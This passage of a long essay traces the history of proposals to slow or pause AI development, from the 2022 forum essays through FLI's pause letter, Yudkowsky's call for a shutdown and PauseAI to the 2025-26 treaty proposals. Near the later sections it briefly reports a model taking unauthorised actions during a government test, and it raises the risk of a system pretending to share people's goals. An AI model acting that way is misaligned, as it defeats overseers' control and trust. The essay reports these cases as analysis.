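Neither man's strategy has clearly won. Fortune reported that some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Concern had therefore reached both groups by 2026, but the signatures do not show who persuaded whom.

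### Allies who want different rules

Campaigners who seek public support soon meet people who oppose AI for other reasons. In December 2022 digital artists were protesting against AI-generated images on the website ArtStation, and some wanted to hire a lobbyist to seek stricter copyright laws. Some of Matthew Barnett's friends favoured joining forces with them. Barnett did not mind people saying that they agreed with the artists about delaying AI, but for a different reason. He objected to backing the artists' policies merely because they were "better than nothing".

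Barnett argued that AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and that a rule blocking one of these leaves the others free to advance. Such a rule would also affect what kind of AI people get. If Congress let companies train commercial models only on works in the public domain, talking to such a model might feel like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago, and researchers might be unable to obtain data they needed for alignment. A bad law could also be hard to replace with a better one. Barnett preferred to wait for a chance to regulate AI openly on the grounds of extinction risk, which he thought most people would naturally care about.

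Quintin Pope agreed with Barnett in a reply to the essay. He thought that the most promising approaches to alignment began with AI imitating people, and that an AI that learned from fewer people would therefore pick up human values less reliably. Chris Leong feared that copyright limits would slow responsible Western projects more than less responsible ones elsewhere.

Others thought Barnett was attacking a position nobody held. The user scasper wrote that people can work with a group for a specific purpose without adopting its whole agenda. In scasper's view, the important question was whether a rule hindered alignment research more than it hindered dangerous research. Stricter copyright would reduce the revenue of companies speeding up risky AI, and scasper asked for a concrete story in which alignment researchers would suffer more. Another commenter thought the safety community would be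 lucky to have any influence on the rules and certainly couldn't choose them by itself.

David Manheim complained that Barnett had condemned cooperation without explaining which kinds were acceptable, but the two differed little in practice. Barnett replied that he would not, for example, fund the artists' lobbying group, and Manheim agreed that donating to it would be ineffective.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, explained how a limit on computing power or data could help or harm, depending on how strict it was. Suppose that today's methods would need 10 units of computing power to produce AGI by brute force, and that this AGI would be unaligned. With better theory, people could build an aligned AGI with 5 units, or an unaligned one with 2.

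| Cap on computing power | What people could build | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 units | An aligned AGI, or an unaligned one using better theory | Blocks the brute-force route and leaves room for a safe one |
| 3 units | Only an unaligned AGI | Dangerous |
| 1 unit | No AGI | Gains time |

A government that started with the strictest cap and raised it gradually would pass through the dangerous range. Kosoy was unsure whether the real thresholds came in this order. If they do, her model is a reason for campaigners not to adopt a limit that someone else chose for other purposes. It also counts against the gradually rising cap that Stein-Perlman preferred as protection against overhang.

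Barnett made one exception, for the case where very powerful AI was less than five years away. He thought it would then be desperate but sensible to join vaguely friendly groups and help them pass badly designed rules. Five years from his essay is December 2027. *Pacing the Frontier* said in July 2026 that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, so his exception may well have applied all along.

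About a year after Grace published her essay, Habryka reviewed it on LessWrong. He thought most of its arguments were good and called it one of the most important posts of 2022, but he also thought the hesitation he had felt when reading an early draft was partly justified. He had since watched people around him try to slow AI with arguments that were more rhetorical than careful.

In Habryka's experience, the arguments that won the most support were about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to romantic relationships. He thought anyone who accepted them would have to oppose a large share of technological progress, which had done more for humanity than anything else. He felt tempted to use these arguments himself. He wrote that allying with people who cared about these issues was probably still a good idea, but that it was hard to have allies without mixing up their beliefs with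 one's own. This is one person's impression, though it fits what he predicted in November 2022.

### The charge that campaigning speeds AI up

Landau-Taylor argued that the safety community had already brought about what it feared, because its years of spreading the belief that people could build an immensely powerful superintelligence had inspired entrepreneurs to try. He had raised this possibility in 2013 with two leading figures in the community, including the head of MIRI. He said both found it entirely plausible and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

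Wentworth had used Musk as an example of the same problem. Musk was one of the first famous people the community convinced that AI was dangerous. He decided that the trouble was a lack of broad access to AGI and helped fund OpenAI. Wentworth noted that quite a few people thought the harm from this outweighed the good from all the community's other outreach.

Landau-Taylor expected lobbying to repeat the mistake. If campaigners convinced American officials that AI was the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, the government would take over the research for military purposes, probably with the same researchers, rather than stop it. He thought the government had responded this way to every powerful new technology of the past century.

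The companies' origins make this warning reasonable. But much of the early talk about AI risk allowed the conclusion that careful people should build AI first, while the campaigners of 2022 wanted people to hold back. Still, an official may believe the campaigners about AI's power and ignore what they say about its danger.

Landau-Taylor also thought campaigners agreed on little except that AI development should slow down. Some wanted laws requiring safety tests, while others thought such tests would create false confidence. Some wanted strict export controls to keep China behind, and others wanted a treaty with China. He believed this made it easy for people with different aims to take over the movement's work. Groups concerned with smaller harms had already adopted the name "AI safety" and then "AI alignment", and each time the original users had switched to another name.

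Landau-Taylor also saw little value in extra time. He thought American institutions were getting worse, so delaying AGI from 2027 to 2032 might leave a less competent government to deal with it. He advised people who feared AI to repair governments, universities and companies instead. LessWrong readers replied that most people who talked about buying time wanted it for technical alignment research, which can advance while politics deteriorates. One added that the world would need both technical progress and enforced agreements to stop others from building dangerous AI. An extra year therefore helps only if research reduces the danger faster than weakening institutions increase it, and Landau-Taylor did not estimate either rate.

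## From the 2022 essays to the 2023 calls for a pause

In March 2023, three months after Grace published her essay, campaigners began publicly asking companies and governments to pause AI development. One of the hosts of the podcast Hear This Idea said in that year's episode *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* that her essay had "preempted" the best-known of these calls. The 2022 essays came first, but it is less clear how far the later campaigners wanted the same things, or whether the essays influenced their campaigns.

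### The letter, the TIME essay and PauseAI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, made the first call in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, and FLI asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

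Companies could keep improving the systems they already had. They would use the six months to write shared safety rules with independent experts, and outside experts would audit their compliance. FLI also wanted governments to set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, fund safety research and make companies liable for harm.

The letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, nor did it define "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI gave a partial answer to the second question on 31 March in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wrote that most researchers thought the total computation in a training run was a good guide to how powerful the resulting system would be, so a pause could cover runs above some threshold, though FLI did not suggest a number.

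More than 1,100 people signed the letter at first, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. The letter had leaked on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added the names of some people who had never agreed to sign.

Yudkowsky refused to sign FLI's letter because he thought a six-month pause was too little, though better than nothing. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, his reply in TIME, came out on 29 March and gives that day as the letter's publication date, but FLI dates the letter 22 March.

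He wanted governments to halt all large training runs worldwide, indefinitely, with no exception for militaries. They would shut down the large computer clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wanted members to be willing to destroy the cluster with an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

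Many readers took this as a call for violence, and some thought he wanted nuclear strikes. In notes he added over the next two days, Yudkowsky explained that he meant conventional strikes, and that governments should carry them out even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. He argued that every law and treaty ultimately depends on force and that people who propose one should be honest about the consequences. He also distinguished lawful force by states from violence by individuals, which he did not support. The essay came up at a White House press briefing, unlike any of the 2022 essays.

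In May 2023 Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he had put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the danger of extinction. The group first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later it organised protests in 13 countries, and it now lists chapters in a dozen countries.

PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would have to approve the release of AI systems and any large training run. Developers could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee safety. The group's example of a large run was training a model with 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 model that often drifted off topic, had 1.5 billion.

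No leading company paused in 2023 in response to any of this. Max Tegmark, the FLI co-founder who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop the companies. He blamed a "race to the bottom" in which executives felt unable to stop alone. Companies that paused some training in 2026 mostly did so after accidents. Fortune reported that Anthropic, for example, stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which a model took unauthorised actions during a British government test.

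### How the demands differed from the 2022 proposals

| | 2022 essays | FLI's letter | Yudkowsky in TIME | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Mostly researchers, companies and funders; for Borlaug, the US Congress | AI companies, or governments if companies refuse | Governments | All UN member states |
| What stops | Anything from publishing results to whole categories of research | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All large training runs and computer clusters | Training beyond GPT-4 without a guarantee of safety |
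| For how long | Seldom stated | At least six months | Indefinitely | Until developers can prove safety |
| What ends the halt | For Grace, strong reason to think the work is safe | Not stated | Not stated | Approval by an international agency |
| How to handle rivals | Conversation, shared standards and similar laws | Include all the main developers | Track chips, and bomb clusters if necessary | A worldwide treaty |
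| Audience | People already worried about AI | Companies, governments and the public | Governments and the public | Governments and the public |

Most of the ideas behind the 2023 calls for a pause were already available in 2022. Grace's list included limits on computing power, national laws and public persuasion. One of the three things she meant by slowing AI was halting a type of work until people have good reason to think it safe, which is what PauseAI wants.

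The campaigners of 2023 specified what should stop and when, whereas Grace had given readers a long list of measures to consider. FLI's letter called for a pause on training rather than on release, which avoided the main gap in Borlaug's plan.

On the podcast, Grace said the question most on her mind was whether slowing AI was good at all, and particularly whether to slow the start of training runs or the release of finished models.

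Even after the letter, the person who had made the fullest case for slowing AI was less sure of it than the campaigners were. In the same conversation, she was also fairly hopeful about alignment. She noted that AI systems had learned to draw convincing human faces from examples, although nobody could have accurately described a face to them in words, and she thought they might learn human values similarly. But she acknowledged the danger that a system might understand what people wanted and only pretend to share their goals.

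FLI also wrote for a much wider audience. The 2022 essays were almost entirely about extinction, while the letter included questions about propaganda, lost jobs and losing control of civilisation. FLI was open about the fear of extinction, which makes its approach more honest than Borlaug's, but it still recruited people who wanted a pause for very different reasons. Habryka later found this kind of alliance very uncomfortable.

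FLI replied to concerns about rivals that the pause covered only the few largest projects and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. This was reasonable in March 2023, when no other public model was as good as GPT-4, but it would be a poor answer now if Chinese companies stayed out of the pause, since their best downloadable models are only about three months behind. FLI also thought the companies might privately welcome a pause, because a promise by all of them would relieve the pressure each felt to continue.

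The short duration had its own drawback. If the companies had stopped for six months and then advanced at double speed until they were back on their old path, they would have caught up a year after the pause began. The pause would then have delayed dangerous AI only if such AI was less than a year away, which few people in 2023 believed. If it was further away, the pause could have been useful only for what people did during it, such as agreeing on safety rules or showing that rivals can stop together. FLI admitted that most of the laws it wanted would take longer than six months.

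PauseAI avoids this problem because it has set no date for training to resume. Belrose had argued that a pause would lead to a sudden jump afterwards. PauseAI published a reply saying that it also supported pausing improvements in the relevant hardware, and that the pause should last at least until people knew how to build safe AI. The agency it proposes could approve some training runs so that alignment researchers could keep learning. These answers deal with much of the objection, but they expand the proposal from halting a few training runs to controlling the chip industry for the long term, which many more people would resist.

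### How Yudkowsky came to ask for a shutdown

A year before his TIME essay, Yudkowsky thought that restraint by the leading developers would only postpone the deadline. Grace also listed him among those who worried that spreading fear about AI would alienate the leading companies. In March 2023, he wrote in TIME that DeepMind had no safety plan and that OpenAI's plan should make any sensible person panic.

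Yudkowsky's two positions rest on consistent factual claims. *AGI ruin* had allowed one exception, a complete worldwide stop to hardware and software progress, and in TIME he asked for something close to that. If a few careful companies stop voluntarily, everyone else can continue, but governments that track chips and are willing to bomb computing clusters can prevent that.

He called the shutdown a last resort, did not expect governments to adopt it, and still expected everyone to die. He thought no plan could work if every country had to agree to it, but that a coalition of nuclear powers could enforce a halt on the others. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

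Yudkowsky had changed his mind about whether it was worth asking. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk of extinction, they tended to answer "maybe we should not build AGI, then". He found this saner than anything he had heard in 20 years from people inside the industry, and it gave him "a tiny flash of hope". By his own measure of dignity, even a small improvement in very poor odds was worth pursuing. He did not mention Grace's essay or any of the others.

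The plan in TIME still falls short of the condition he set in 2022, because he did not ask for a halt to research on algorithms. He relied instead on lowering the cap on computing power as algorithms improved. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year. The cap would then have to fall by a factor of about a billion over the 30 years he thought safety might take. If GPT-4 took 10,000 chips about three months to train, a billionth of that is little more than a minute's work for one chip, and no government could police a cap that low.

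Algorithms would not improve that steadily, especially if researchers had no large computers for experiments. A cap might well hold for ten years, but an indefinite shutdown would eventually have to restrict research as well as hardware. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accepted this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which proposes making it illegal to publish research on more powerful AI methods.

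### Whether the essays influenced the campaigns

The clearest case of influence is Sigal Samuel's article *The case for slowing down AI* (2023), on the news site Vox. It appeared before the letter, since the magazine HOLO quoted it on 20 March in *Safety First!* (2023). Grace had subtitled her essay "Averting doom by not building the doom machine", and Samuel wrote that people could "just ... not build the doom machine".

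Samuel also interviewed Grace and quoted her essay at length. Samuel answered three objections that Grace had discussed: that slowing AI is futile, that China would win, and that researchers need advanced AI to make it safe. She borrowed Grace's ideas for a secretive journal and for a Chinese offer to slow down together, and repeated Grace's mistake about strep A vaccines.

Besides Grace, Samuel drew on researchers at Anthropic for several ideas about the incentives of AI companies. She also interviewed Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who wanted to stop making AI more powerful for five to ten years, let society adjust, take one small step forward and then wait another five to ten years. That pause would have been much longer than the one FLI requested a few days later. Samuel was plainly writing in March because of the new technology. She opened with Microsoft's launch of its Bing chatbot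 and went on to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Two of the 28 people Grace thanked by name in her essay for discussion or encouragement, Jaan Tallinn and Anthony Aguirre, were among FLI's founders, so they must have known of her arguments before the letter. But she also thanked Rohin Shah and Matthew Barnett, who disagreed with important parts of the case for slowing AI, so being thanked does not show that someone was persuaded. Tallinn and Aguirre may equally have favoured a slowdown already and encouraged her to write about it.

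FLI said its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several organisations concerned with AI, which it did not name. Grace ran AI Impacts, so she could have been consulted, but there is no sign that she was. The letter cites 12 works on the dangers of AI, five of them from 2022, but none of the essays on slowing AI. This is weak evidence that the essays did not influence the letter, since FLI cited those works to show that AI was risky, not to defend a pause.

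Some of the overlap has other explanations. Grace and FLI both cited human cloning and the genetic modification of people as technologies that societies had held back, and both mentioned the 1975 Asilomar meeting. These are standard examples, and FLI had held its own conference at Asilomar in 2017 to write principles for AI. On limiting computing power, FLI quoted OpenAI's recent statement that advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models, and replied, "That point is now."

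Habryka's review is the best evidence that Grace's essay changed minds inside the AI safety community. He found its influence hard to judge, but his best guess was that it had been very influential. Around the time it appeared, he and many others changed their strategies, and slowing AI became a much more common goal. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before the essay, so either could have prompted these changes. Grace had been arguing with people and circulating a draft for months, which would have prepared some of them to change their minds when ChatGPT came out.

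Borlaug's change of view is weaker evidence than it appears that the 2022 essays led to the 2023 calls for a pause. A year after the July 2022 essay, Borlaug recommended a cap on computing power that would fall over time, almost exactly as Yudkowsky had in TIME about four months earlier, so Borlaug may have taken the idea from him. Meindertsma founded PauseAI because of the danger itself, and the group's account of its origins does not mention the 2022 essays.

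The new chatbots alone could explain the timing of the 2023 calls. More than 100 million people were using ChatGPT by January 2023 (Murray, 2023). In February, Microsoft's chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and FLI published its letter about two weeks later. Before ChatGPT's release, lc's essay had been public for nearly eight months and Borlaug's for about four, without any comparable campaign.

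FLI's staff have described events in the same way. They wrote in March 2023 that the letter had expressed "a huge undercurrent of concern", and Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, still thought that it represented widespread and rapidly growing worry about AI. A campaigning organisation would probably say this whatever had inspired the letter. But FLI had been organising open letters about AI since 2015, so it already knew how to do this without a forum post.

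The chatbots most likely determined when the calls came and how many people listened. The essays probably made some safety researchers readier to support a pause, and at least one journalist took most of her arguments from Grace. The dates and shared ideas are not enough to show that the people who drafted the letter would not have written it without Grace. That would take an account from the drafters themselves.

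Grace soon took her argument about races to readers beyond LessWrong in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, an essay for TIME. She added that it may matter little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it matters a great deal to researchers and investors who hope for fame and money. Talk of an arms race, she argued, makes their interests look like everyone's. She also mentioned lobbying governments for rules and agreements, which the campaigners were by then doing.

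The letter changed public debate more than it changed the companies. FLI credited it with starting a global conversation and, in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), listed what followed, including hearings in the US Congress and a stricter draft of the EU's AI law. Some of that would have happened anyway, since European lawmakers had begun work on their law years earlier. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged more cautiously that the organisers had failed to win a pause but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI, which is roughly what Grace had hoped public persuasion might do.

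### The demands of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 every leading developer had passed GPT-4, and campaigners were no longer asking for a six-month pause. In September, Yudkowsky and Soares again demanded a worldwide halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggested that an international authority monitor anyone who owned more than about eight of the best chips of 2024. Researchers at MIRI then drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. A run of that size would cost around $1 million, and the strongest models already far exceeded it. MIRI did not consider those models dangerous in themselves, but set the limit low to account for future improvements in algorithms.

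In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 134,000 people have signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. These conditions fill one gap in the 2023 letter, which did not state what should end the pause. They also bring FLI close to Grace's idea of halting a category of work until it is safe. But the statement sets no threshold, so a company could sign it, keep training larger models and maintain that none was superintelligent yet.

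Policy researchers have tried to design the mechanisms that earlier proposals lacked. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommends a threshold of computing power above which developers would need strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit the models and the companies' security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Most developers could continue under this plan unless an audit found such risks, whereas Yudkowsky would stop them all at the outset.

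In 2026, Amodei's plan for a coordinated slowdown and the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* both framed the issue as one of pace. In some ways they are closer to the 2022 essays than to the 2023 campaigns. Larsen and colleagues had hoped that worried employees would change what their companies did, and Grace had wanted researchers to agree in advance on when to pause. Neither had expected the companies to depend on AI for so much of their research by the time the 2026 proposals appeared.

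Supporting a slower pace no longer requires believing that AI will probably kill everyone. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), an August blog post by someone who missed the chance to sign the employees' petition, mainly argues that society is fragile and needs time to adapt to very rapid change. It also blames the companies' speed on competition and their need to justify their valuations.
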